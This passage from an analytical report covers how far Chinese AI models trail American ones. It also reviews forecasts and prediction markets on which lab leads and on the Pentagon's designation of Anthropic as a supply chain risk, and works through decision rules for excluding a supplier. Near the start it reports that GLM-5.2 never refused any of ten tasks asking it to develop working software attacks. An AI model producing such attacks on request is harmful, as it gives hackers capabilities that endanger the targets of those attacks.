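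The estimated lag fell from eight months to six in one spring, but some of that drop may come from a change in tests between the two evaluations. The July evaluation did not test abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2's PortBench score was no better than V4 Pro's.

A lag in ability can mislead someone worried about misuse, because a weaker model that helps may be more useful to a hacker without special access than a stronger one that refuses. In the July evaluation, CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do, but ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software.

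### Kimi K3 and the officials' estimates

In March 2026 some US officials estimated that the country was 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for national defence, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. That lead depends on contracts, training and access to classified networks as well as on models, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch's or CAISI's figures. By summer, though, policymakers were taking comfort in the same 6 to 12 months as a measure of the lead in models themselves, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). CAISI's eight-month estimate falls within that range, and its six-month estimate for GLM-5.2 is at the bottom of it.

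Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. The Axios article *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), published the next day, described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. On Arena, a site that ranks models, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means programming what users see on a screen. It also placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in the site's general text ranking and cost 40% less.

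A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the leading models. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in web browser software into working attacks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it in 20 of the 41 on average. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

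These results suggest two different lags. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps on the same network with the same token limit, which would put Kimi K3 about five months behind. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do that, in April, so by this measure the lag is only about three months. The five-month figure is safer because one success in ten is weak evidence. The two institutes also called the work preliminary, and they based their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone.

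Estimates from the autumn pointed in opposite directions. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) covers a 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence report that put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from about 9% in May. The figure compares the best DeepSeek and Anthropic models on one benchmark, LiveBench, where they scored 81.1 and 83.4. It doesn't show how far behind DeepSeek is in time, because 2.3 points could be a year of progress if the best scores on the test have almost stopped rising.

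Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might grow to nine months if Chinese developers lose access to chips and to American models' outputs. For the current lag, the article cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though a recent change in the index's method had counted somewhat against Chinese models.

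### Why followers look closer than they are

The gap between public and private tests probably has two main causes. One is contamination, when test questions or answers end up in the training data. This can happen by accident if a developer fails to filter text from the internet. The other is deliberate tuning, when a developer keeps whatever changes raise its scores on well-known benchmarks. American companies do this too, but Epoch thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do it more aggressively. Leading closed developers also have more paying customers whose complaints show them where a model fails, so the lag on real work may be even longer than the lag on private tests, although nobody has measured it.

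In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects its answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This is much cheaper than working out how to get those answers independently. Unlike contamination, it shortens the lag by actually improving the follower. But a developer can only copy a model it can question, so distillation alone can't put its model ahead of the public frontier or teach it what an unreleased model can do.

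Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some support for this in the hacking results. Anthropic's public models refuse much hacking work, so a model trained on their answers would plausibly learn general programming well and hacking badly. Kimi K3's scores fit that pattern, but they would also fit it if Moonshot had simply put less effort into hacking skills. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. The allegations still matter to buyers because they have led to talk of US bans on Chinese models.

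American developers now make copying harder by hiding most of a model's reasoning, and Anthropic announced stronger defences in October. Tom's Hardware reports that these measures are affecting DeepSeek. Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it can rent fewer advanced chips since the US tightened its rules for data centres in Asia. If both reports are right, the lag should grow over the next few releases.

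Unreleased models also make the measured lag too short, as Epoch acknowledges. The true lag is the measured lag plus the time by which the leader's internal models are ahead of its public ones, minus the same figure for the follower. If the measured lag is six months, the leader is two months ahead of its own public models, and the follower has nothing in reserve, the true lag is eight months. Followers can hold models back too. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before the date it had set for publishing the weights. Restricted models have a similar effect to unreleased ones. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and the restricted Mythos Preview at 57.2%, so GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by nearly twice as much as it trailed GPT-5.5.

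### The DeepSeek surprise of January 2025

When DeepSeek released R1, many people concluded that China had caught up. The Council on Foreign Relations says the model briefly sank US stock markets. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, close to $600 billion. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips. That figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments.

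When R1 came out, it was close to the best models anyone could buy, but about half a year behind one that OpenAI had shown and not yet released. In the table that Epoch used for its study of Chinese models, R1 scores 139.3 and OpenAI's o3-mini, released 11 days later, scores 141.0, a gap well within the margins of error. But OpenAI had already announced o3, which scores 146.8, in December 2024.

Later tests also showed where R1 was weak. In CAISI's December 2025 table, it scores 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, close to GPT-5's 89.8%. On SWE-bench Verified it scores 25.4% against GPT-5's 63.0%, and on Cybench 16.7% against 73.5%. GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, so these figures don't measure how far R1 trailed in January. They do show that R1 was much better at exam questions than at long practical tasks, and most of the excitement about R1 had been about its exam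 results.

The larger mistake was to treat an unusually small gap as the start of China overtaking the United States, when the gap went on to widen. In Epoch's study, whose newest models date from December 2025, no Chinese model had matched o3 eight months after o3's release. The reaction to V4 Pro in April 2026 was muted by comparison, but Kimi K3 set off a similar alarm three months later.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the first shock never wore off. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes a persistent worry in Washington that benchmarks miss some Chinese advantage. The worry has some basis, because benchmarks do miss a lot. But the most obvious gap suggests that benchmarks overstate the ability of Chinese open models, which do worse on tests they could not have been trained on.

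American officials misjudged a rival in a similar way between 1957 and 1961. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, US intelligence forecast in December 1957 that it could have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles by mid-1959. In August 1958, another estimate said it could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had four, and the United States had several dozen. In both cases, fear shaped people's guesses about what they couldn't see. But the cases also differ. Officials in 1958 thought the United States was about to fall behind, while every overall measure of AI ability described here has American developers ahead, even though Kimi K3 led one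 coding ranking. US officials couldn't inspect Soviet missiles, whereas anyone with enough computers can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it within days. Satellite photographs settled the missile question for some time, but they can't reveal unreleased models, and a count of those models would be out of date within months.

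## How forecasters handle an uncertain frontier

Forecasters have to quantify the frontier even though nobody can see all of it. To predict how good the best model will be next December, they need to know how good the best one is now, and the published scores are always somewhat out of date. Economists have the same problem with growth in the current quarter, so they estimate it before the official figures come out and call the estimate a nowcast. Someone also has to decide afterwards whether a forecast came true, usually from public information alone.

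Forecasters find it hard to write questions whose answers are both useful and checkable. A government would like to know which company has the most capable AI system in existence, but no outsider can check the answer. Anyone can check which company is first on a certain website at noon on 31 January, but that is much less useful to know.

### Questions that somebody can settle

Many question writers name a leaderboard and a date. In *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*, a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, 67 people predicted who would lead Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2025. Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, ranks models by users' votes. The final forecast gave Google a 93% chance, and Google was first. Even for this simple question, the organisers had to announce which of Chatbot Arena's tables they would use after the website changed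 its layout in May.

The crowd was right about the website, but OpenAI had the top model in Epoch AI's tables that day, as it had since April. Google took the lead there four days later with Gemini 3 Pro. Anyone who read the 93% as the chance that Google had the most capable model would have misunderstood it.

Other questions use a capability index. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes MNX, a new exchange from people at the prediction market Manifold, where traders can bet on the highest score any model will reach on Epoch's index by the end of 2026. The index measures ability better than users' votes do, but its method can change while people hold their bets. Epoch's revision in November moved the scores of strong models by about 1 point on average, which is nearly a month of progress.

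Question writers also have to decide whether to count all of a company's models or only those it has released. Sentinel, a team that publishes a weekly brief on global risks, asked in 2025 whether Meta would have the most capable general-purpose system "internally" on 31 December. Its forecasters put the probability at 8%. The word "internally" makes the question about the true frontier, but nobody can settle it if the contest is close. This hardly mattered for Meta, because its public models were so far behind. If the question had been about OpenAI and Google, forecasters could have argued about the answer for years.

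A question about whether a company has released a model is easier to settle than one about whether it has built one, but the company can change the answer without changing what it can do. Suppose someone predicted in August 2026 that OpenAI would have a model clearly better than GPT-6 Astra by the end of October. If the reports about the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra are right, OpenAI had such a model but didn't release it, so the forecast was correct even though a question about public release would have counted it as wrong.

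A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones if developers go as fast as is technically feasible. The group thinks this is more informative than guessing how likely governments or companies are to slow development. It may be right, but nobody can observe whether developers are going as fast as they could. If a milestone arrives two years late, the forecasters may have been wrong about the technology, or developers may have gone slower than they could. Conditions work better when they are public events with a date, such as a court agreeing to hear a case.

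### What markets on "the best model" pay out on

On Polymarket, a share in an event pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 21 cents means traders think it has roughly a 21% chance. One series of markets asks which company has the best model at the end of a month. According to the rules in Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January*, the winner was the company whose model had the highest score on LMArena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 January 2026. This version used the leaderboard with "style control" on, which corrects for features such as the length and formatting of answers. Ties went to the company whose name came first alphabetically.

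Other markets cover particular kinds of work, such as Polymarket's *Which company has the best Math AI model end of June*. These account slightly better for different companies leading in different fields, but they use LMArena too, so they still depend on what its users ask and prefer.

A prediction market on which company has the best AI model leaves out most restricted and unreleased models. It pays the same whether the winner leads by one point or fifty, and it ignores the price of the models. It is also settled on the rankings at a single moment, so a better model released an hour later doesn't count. The market may predict the leader at that moment quite accurately, but that isn't what someone choosing a supplier for three years needs to know.

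In principle the price can contain private information, because an employee who knows that a strong model is about to come out can bet on it. But the employee profits only if the model reaches the leaderboard in time, so the price would contain a little information about a release date and almost none about models the company plans to keep private.

### Ranges and groups of forecasters

When a measurement is poor, giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure. By July 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, said only that these models often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. That range spans one doubling, or about four months of progress at the pace he gives. He also cites a METR rule of thumb that, of the tasks models complete half the time overall, they always succeed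 at about a third, sometimes succeed at another third and never succeed at the rest. Two people could therefore agree on the range and still disagree about what a model can do for a particular buyer.

Forecasters can also combine several people's estimates. Sentinel uses the geometric mean and publishes the lowest and highest individual answers beside it. For Meta, the range was 5% to 18%. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If three forecasters said 5%, 8% and 18%, their geometric mean would be 9.0%, while the ordinary average would be 10.3%. The geometric mean gives more weight to lower estimates than the ordinary average does, and the result depends slightly on whether forecasters estimate the chance that an event will happen or the chance that it won't. The same three people would put the chance that it won't happen at 95%, 92% and 82%, which combine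 to 89.5%, so the two results add up to 98.5% instead of 100%.

Combining people's forecasts cancels out their individual errors, but not the errors they share. If all the forecasters rely on the same public rankings, and a company has a much better model that none of them knows about, the combined forecast will be as wrong as the individual ones, even though their narrow range would look reassuring.

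### How well forecasts have done

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025. Most worked in AI or had studied it, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Test | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
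|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record for a fast-moving field, though the table makes some forecasts look better or worse than they were, for reasons the forecasters could not control. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them, in which case the forecast was too low. The SWE-bench forecast was too high, but the forecasters may have misjudged the test rather than the models' ability, because the faulty checks that OpenAI later found probably put 88% out of reach for a model that solved the tasks legitimately.

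Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some forecasters expected companies not to report high scores, because skill at hacking would bring them more scrutiny. Anyone who relies on published results has to forecast what companies will disclose as well as what models can do. Other respondents thought the test was hard and did not extrapolate from past scores.

The survey also gave forecasters some outdated starting figures. OpenAI announced o3's results while the survey still showed older models' scores, and o3 raised the best known score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated the figures several weeks later, but some people had apparently answered using the old ones. For revenue, the survey put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure that was several months old. The median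 forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, 3.4 times as much, and the result was $30.4 billion. A better starting figure was about $6.4 billion, and the same growth from there gives about $21.8 billion. The old figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the error, and the rest came from growth that almost nobody expected.

Some questions depended on the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. Another question, about persuasion, could not be answered because OpenAI dropped the category. When a question relies on a company's own label, the company can make it unanswerable by dropping the label.

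The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records has made larger errors. It forecast a score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, reached 33%. By May 2026, models had also nearly reached the panel's year-end forecasts for the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Both forecasts were too low, as were those for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. Forecasters do not always expect too little, since the 2025 survey was too high on SWE-bench, but anyone relying on a consensus forecast should probably plan for faster progress than the forecast implies.

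These questions were all about how high the top score would go. There is much less evidence on how well forecasters predict who will hold it. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome over all possible answers, so 0 is the best score and 2 is the worst. The crowd's final forecast on Chatbot Arena scores about 0.007. In Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, the crowd gave OpenAI 29% and "another organization", the correct answer, 28%. That forecast scores 0.65, only a little better than the 0.86 for giving all seven answers the same chance. The crowd had 23 members, and a famous name may have attracted some of them. Two questions are too few to show how well forecasters predict leaders, but the easy one, on Chatbot Arena, was about a ranking that anyone could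 check every day until the deadline.

### Starting from an uncertain present

The AI Futures Project uses a nowcast to predict when AI will be able to take over programming at a leading company. It defines the milestone, which it calls Automated Coder, as an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The nowcast is of uplift, the factor by which AI currently speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the model, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

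months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

In the summer of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that the milestone was about 21 months away, assuming a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. His figure of 2 is a judgement between very different pieces of evidence. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thinks is too low, and he treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April, but employees of an AI company probably overestimate how much AI helps them. With the same doubling time, the milestone is 44 months away if the current uplift is 1.04 and 13 months away if it is 4, so uncertainty about the current uplift alone moves the date by about two and a half years.

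A similar calculation can locate the best unreleased model on Epoch's index:

best internal score ≈ best public score + (release delay in months / 12) × points per year

Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Estimates of how long developers keep a model before releasing it are mostly guesses, so one to six months is a reasonable range. Progress has been 14 to 15 points a year, which would put the best unreleased model between about 175 (174 + 1.2) and 182 (174 + 7.5). Using 14 points instead of 15 lowers the high end by only half a point. If progress is now twice as fast, as METR estimates, the range becomes 176 to 189.

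The public score is uncertain too. GPT-5.5's interval in the spring was about 10 points wide. If Fable 5.2's is similar and the errors are independent, the combined range is about 12 points, so the delay adds only about 2. The calculation also assumes steady progress and does not separately estimate capabilities in hacking or biology, where restricted models differ most from public ones.

The method passes one easy test. On 31 January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, one of the best models then on sale, which scores 141.0 in one of Epoch's tables. Assuming a release delay of one to six months, the best internal model at that time would have scored between 142 and 149. OpenAI already had o3, which scored 146.8 after its release in April. The test is easy because the range is so wide. The o3 that went on sale may also have been better than the one OpenAI announced in December.

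The nowcast is more useful for comparing two companies. Suppose company B's best public model is 3 points behind company A's, and each company's delay is equally likely to be anywhere between one and six months. If models improve by 14 points a year, B is ahead internally only if its delay is at least 2.6 months longer than A's, which has about a 12% chance. If progress is twice as fast, the difference needs to be only 1.3 months, and the chance rises to about 28%. A buyer can usually accept that risk. A government that wants to be sure it has access to the strongest existing model can't treat a 3-point public lead as proof that A has it.

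### Forecasts about the Anthropic designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic attracted many forecasts, but several of the probabilities refer to different events. The Pentagon made two designations, each under a different law. One law covers the Pentagon's own purchases, and the other, according to *Anthropic vs USG*, affects federal agencies more broadly. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, one in California and one in Washington, DC, so one could be overturned while the other remained in force.

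In early March, Astral Codex Ten reported that prediction market odds favored Anthropic in court and that the designation had a 28% chance of sticking. A federal judge in California cancelled one of the two designations in August, and the other still stands. Whether the designation "stuck" therefore depends on which one is counted and what deadline is used.

On Manifold, where people bet with play money, users disagreed about the word "declares". In the comments on *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs US Gov*, one user complained that the site had settled "The Pentagon declares Anthropic a supply chain risk" too early, because officials had announced the designation but not completed the legal process. Another replied that announcing something is declaring it. Both readings are reasonable, so the question was badly written.

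The same market gave a 76% chance that a court would grant an injunction blocking the designation, and a 54% chance that the injunction would survive six months. If the second event requires the first, these prices imply about a 71% chance that an injunction would last six months once granted. Another copy of the market, *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs US Gov*, has prices of 85% and 61%, which imply almost the same figure. The newsletter *AISN #71* reports that the California judge granted a preliminary injunction against one of the designations. She replaced it with a permanent one in August, about five months later. On a strict reading, the original injunction didn't survive six months, although the permanent one was a better result for Anthropic.

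*Anthropic vs USG* was the most careful public forecast. It was published on 12 March by a forecaster whom the forecasting site Metaculus paid to compete with its users. The question was whether Anthropic would still be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May, and the answer would be no only if both designations were gone or a court had blocked both. The Metaculus community gave a 50% chance of yes, and the forecaster, after running 200,000 simulations, gave 43%.

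The simulation combined estimated probabilities for each step. The California court had an 83% chance of granting relief and a 45% chance that its order would also cover the broader law. The Washington court had a 70% chance of granting relief, though perhaps not in time, and the government had about a 22% chance of getting a blocked designation reinstated while it appealed. The forecaster also looked at earlier lawsuits over the Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies. Xiaomi and Luokung asked for emergency relief and got it after 39 and 62 days, and the Pentagon removed a third company before the court ruled. Two others that didn't ask for emergency relief lost after 18 months. These cases were a sensible source of base rates, though a handful of cases about foreign companies is limited evidence.

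The forecaster's first model had given 14%, because the forecaster thought that either court could rule on both designations. Reading the law and the question more closely raised the forecast to 43%, without any new event. The California court then blocked one designation and the other stayed in force, which was the most likely way for Anthropic to remain designated under the corrected model. By the rules as the post describes them, the answer on 1 May was yes. The 43% forecast has a Brier score of 0.65, the community's 50% scores 0.50, and the original 14% would have scored 1.48.

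These are the main forecasts that state an event and a deadline. Polymarket's *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by* required an official reversal or a final court ruling, so the preliminary injunction didn't count. Accrue's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon* reproduces the rules for a different event, a commercial agreement. A court victory alone would not satisfy those rules. Orrery, a site that tracks market prices, recorded the price in mid-May. The November forecast comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

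| Source of the probability | Event | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community, March | Still designated on 1 May | 50% | Yes |
| *Anthropic vs USG*, March | Still designated on 1 May | 43% | Yes |
| Polymarket | Designation formally removed by 31 May | 21% | No |
| Polymarket, March | Deal with the Pentagon by 1 May | 14% | Apparently not |
| Orrery, May | Deal with the Pentagon by 30 June | 23% | Apparently not |
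| FutureSearch, November | Both designations formally gone before 21 May 2027 | 11% | Open |

The 21% is weak evidence of what informed people believed, because traders had bet only $1,748 on that date. Even so, it pointed in the right direction, since the Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a supply chain risk in September, according to OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026).

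One forecast in *Anthropic vs USG* gave a 91% chance that the government would still be shutting Anthropic out in practice on 1 May, whatever the courts did. By then the Pentagon had not relented, but other parts of the government were negotiating for access to Mythos Preview, so people could reasonably judge the forecast right or wrong. This practical question may have been more important than the legal one, but its ambiguity shows why question writers so often choose legal questions.

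The deadline of a forecasting question also matters. Sentinel asked whether the government or the courts would reverse the designation by the end of 2027. A reader of its blog objected that the uncertainty would do most of its damage long before then, and suggested a deadline of about two months. Sentinel agreed that Anthropic would need to win quickly.

Some well-known forecasters gave no figures. On the day the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic expired, Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, called the threatened designation "likely illegal" without giving a probability, and a reader asked him for probabilities. He had come 14th out of 421 in the 2025 survey, so his numbers would have been useful. The next day, Silver (2026), in *13 thoughts on Anthropic, OpenAI and the Department of War*, wrote that the government might back down, but gave no odds. He also thought Claude was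 the best model and that it wasn't particularly close. Three days later, Sanders and Schneier called the leading models a virtual tie. Nobody can score statements like "likely" or "not close", so it is hard to learn from them afterwards.

FutureSearch's 11% forecast depends on the Washington court or the Pentagon removing the broader designation, and on the California ruling surviving the government's appeal. FutureSearch puts the chance that the California ruling survives until the deadline at about 90%, which implies about a 12% chance that the broader designation is removed. A panel of three judges upheld that designation in September by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. If the full court agrees, that would cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force until a new ruling. In a comparable case, the court took about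 six months to reach the hearing. A settlement could come sooner, but government contracts make up less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company has little reason to give way.

Some agencies may still be able to use Claude even if a designation is unlikely to be formally removed. In March the forecaster on Metaculus expected that Anthropic might win in court but remain shut out in practice. By November the opposite was partly true. A designation was still in force, but according to FutureSearch, Anthropic's work with the agency that buys for the civilian government was expanding.

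## Choosing or excluding a supplier when the leader is unknown

Buyers need AI models now, so they can't wait until outsiders agree on which company leads. A government that distrusts one of the leading companies must also decide whether to go on buying from it, without knowing how good that company's next model will be. It has four main choices:

| Choice | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
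| Depend on one supplier | Lowest cost to set up and run | The supplier falls behind or withdraws, and the buyer has no replacement ready |
| Keep several | A replacement is ready, and each job can go to the model that does it best | Higher costs, and more companies handling sensitive data |
| Exclude one outright | Removes the risk that this supplier poses | The excluded company makes a breakthrough that the buyer can't use |
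| Exclude one, with waivers for exceptional need | Removes most of the risk but allows access in an emergency | Officials grant waivers too easily, or too late to help |

In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", Anthropic, and could not simply turn on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. He promised this would never happen again, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). By then the department had made agreements with eight AI developers.

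### A rule for exclusion

Excluding a supplier removes a risk, but the buyer must use the next best model in the months when the excluded supplier leads. It may also miss a breakthrough. A simple rule compares the two sides:

exclude if R > p·d·T + q·L

- R is the value of the risk that exclusion removes.
- p is the share of months in which the excluded supplier has the best model for the buyer's work.
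- d is the loss in each of those months from using the next best model.
- T is the number of months the exclusion lasts.
- q is the chance that, during that time, only this supplier makes a breakthrough, meaning that it gains an ability nobody else can match for a while.
- L is the additional loss if it does and the buyer can't use it.

The buyer can measure R, d and L in any common unit, such as dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that R = 8, p = 0.4, d = 1, T = 12 and L = 40. The loss over the ordinary months is 0.4 × 1 × 12 = 4.8 units, which leaves 3.2 units of benefit to set against a possible breakthrough. Exclusion is worthwhile only if 40q is less than 3.2, so q must be below 0.08. Two officials who agree on every other number could still reach opposite decisions if one puts the chance of a breakthrough at 5% and the other at 10%.

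If the excluded supplier led as often as OpenAI led Epoch's index between early 2024 and mid-2026, p would be about 0.75. The buyer would lose 9 units in the ordinary months alone, so exclusion wouldn't be worthwhile even if a breakthrough were impossible. But p should refer to the buyer's own work, and a company that leads a general index may rarely lead in the buyer's field.

L depends largely on how quickly rivals catch up. A loss of 40 could mean 10 units a month for four months. If a permitted supplier caught up after two months, L would be 20 and the limit on q would rise to 0.16. But some losses don't end when a rival catches up. If an enemy used a weakness that only the excluded model could have found, the buyer couldn't undo the damage.

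A 1% chance of losing 40 units also counts the same under the rule as a certain loss of 0.4 units. Many governments would accept a larger certain loss to avoid a disaster, and they should set the limit on q lower than the formula does.

### What a waiver adds, and how it can fail

If a waiver lets the buyer recover three quarters of L, the remaining loss from a breakthrough is 10 units, so exclusion is worthwhile as long as q is below 3.2 / 10 = 0.32. An official who is unsure whether the chance of a breakthrough is 5% or 25% could not use the rule to decide on outright exclusion, but could exclude with a waiver in either case.

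That result assumes that the waiver works quickly. If the advantage from a breakthrough lasts four months and the loss is spread evenly over them, the buyer must have the model working within one month to recover three quarters of the loss. If reconnecting the supplier takes three months, the waiver recovers only a quarter, and the limit on q falls to about 0.11. Michael's remark about classified systems suggests that a delay of months is plausible. A buyer could avoid the delay by keeping the excluded supplier's software approved and its own staff trained to use it, but it would then keep some of the risk it wanted to remove.

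An easy waiver has the opposite problem. If officials grant waivers for convenience, the supplier stays in use and the exclusion removes less risk. If it removes 6 units instead of 8, the limit on q for exclusion with a waiver falls from 0.32 to 0.12, and outright exclusion is the better choice when q is below about 0.07. If it removes 4.8 units or less, exclusion with a waiver has no net benefit at any value of q.

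The Pentagon may skip its usual review of an autonomous weapon when there is an urgent military need. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, the defence act for 2026 now requires it to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and explain the reason, the system covered and the expected duration. Because the Pentagon reports after granting a waiver, the requirement doesn't delay urgent ones. A similar rule for AI suppliers wouldn't prevent bad waivers, but Congress would notice if waivers had become routine.

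### Suppliers that a buyer can't trust

Some people object that capability shouldn't count in a supplier's favour if the supplier is untrustworthy. The rule can partly account for this, because a more capable model can do more harm if its developer is hostile. R, the risk removed by exclusion, would then rise with a breakthrough. If it rose by 30 units, the net loss would be 10 units, and the limit on q would be 0.32 even without a waiver. If it rose by more than 40, a breakthrough would be a further reason to exclude the company.

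How far R rises depends on why the buyer distrusts the supplier. A government that fears sabotage or spying by a foreign state should expect the danger to grow as the model improves. Basumallik and colleagues note that the 2026 defence act bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, and better benchmark scores would not weaken the case for the ban. If the dispute is about contract terms, the danger may hardly change as the model improves, and the buyer loses more by excluding the supplier as its lead grows.

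A buyer may also refuse to give up some things however large the gain in capability, for example because a law forbids a purchase. The rule then doesn't determine the decision, but the buyer can still use it to estimate the loss from refusing, which is 4.8 + 40q with these numbers.

### What better information is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision if the buyer learns a fact before making it. Suppose the buyer thinks q is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.30, and must either keep the supplier or exclude it outright. The average q is 0.16, so exclusion is worth 3.2 − 0.16 × 40 = −3.2 on average. Keeping the supplier counts as 0, so the buyer keeps it.

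If the buyer could learn the true value first, it would exclude the supplier when q is 0.02 and gain 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4 units. When q is 0.30, it would keep the supplier and gain nothing. Each case has a 50% chance, so the information is worth:

0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.2 units

The buyer should pay up to 1.2 units for a perfect answer, slightly more than the loss from one month without the leading model, but no real test of the frontier is perfect. If a test identifies the right value of q 80% of the time, a result of "low" still leaves a 20% chance that q is 0.30. The average value of q after that result is 0.076, only just below the limit, and the test is worth 0.08 units. A test that is right less than about 79% of the time is worth nothing, because the buyer would keep the supplier whatever the result. Public rankings are worth little for this decision because they contain almost no information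 about unreleased models.

A good waiver can remove the need to learn q. With a waiver that recovers three quarters of L and lets in no extra risk, exclusion is worth 3.0 units if q is 0.02 and 0.2 units if q is 0.30. Both values are positive, so learning q wouldn't change the decision. On average the waiver option is worth 1.6 units, more than perfect information is worth without a waiver. It loses that advantage over perfect information if careless waivers let back in more than 0.4 of the 8 units of risk that exclusion removes.

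### Waiting before an irreversible choice

The buyer can also postpone the decision. Suppose it could learn q by testing the supplier's models for three months, and that the benefits and costs of exclusion build up evenly over the year. Any exclusion would last only nine months, so waiting is worth three quarters of 1.2 units, or 0.9. That is less than learning q immediately is worth, but more than deciding without knowing it. Excluding the supplier at once and readmitting it if q turned out to be high would lose an expected 0.8 units in the first three months. That leaves 0.1 units overall, minus the cost of reconnecting the supplier.

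If R were 12, however, exclusion would be worth 0.8 units even without the information. The buyer should then exclude the supplier first and investigate afterwards, provided that readmitting it would cost almost nothing.

Economists study such choices as real options. A company that can delay building a factory holds something like a financial option, because it can invest if prices rise and stay out if they fall. It gives up that option when it spends the money. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under ordinary assumptions a company should wait until a project is worth twice what it costs. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, developed this into a general theory in which waiting is worth more when the future is more uncertain and the decision is harder to reverse.

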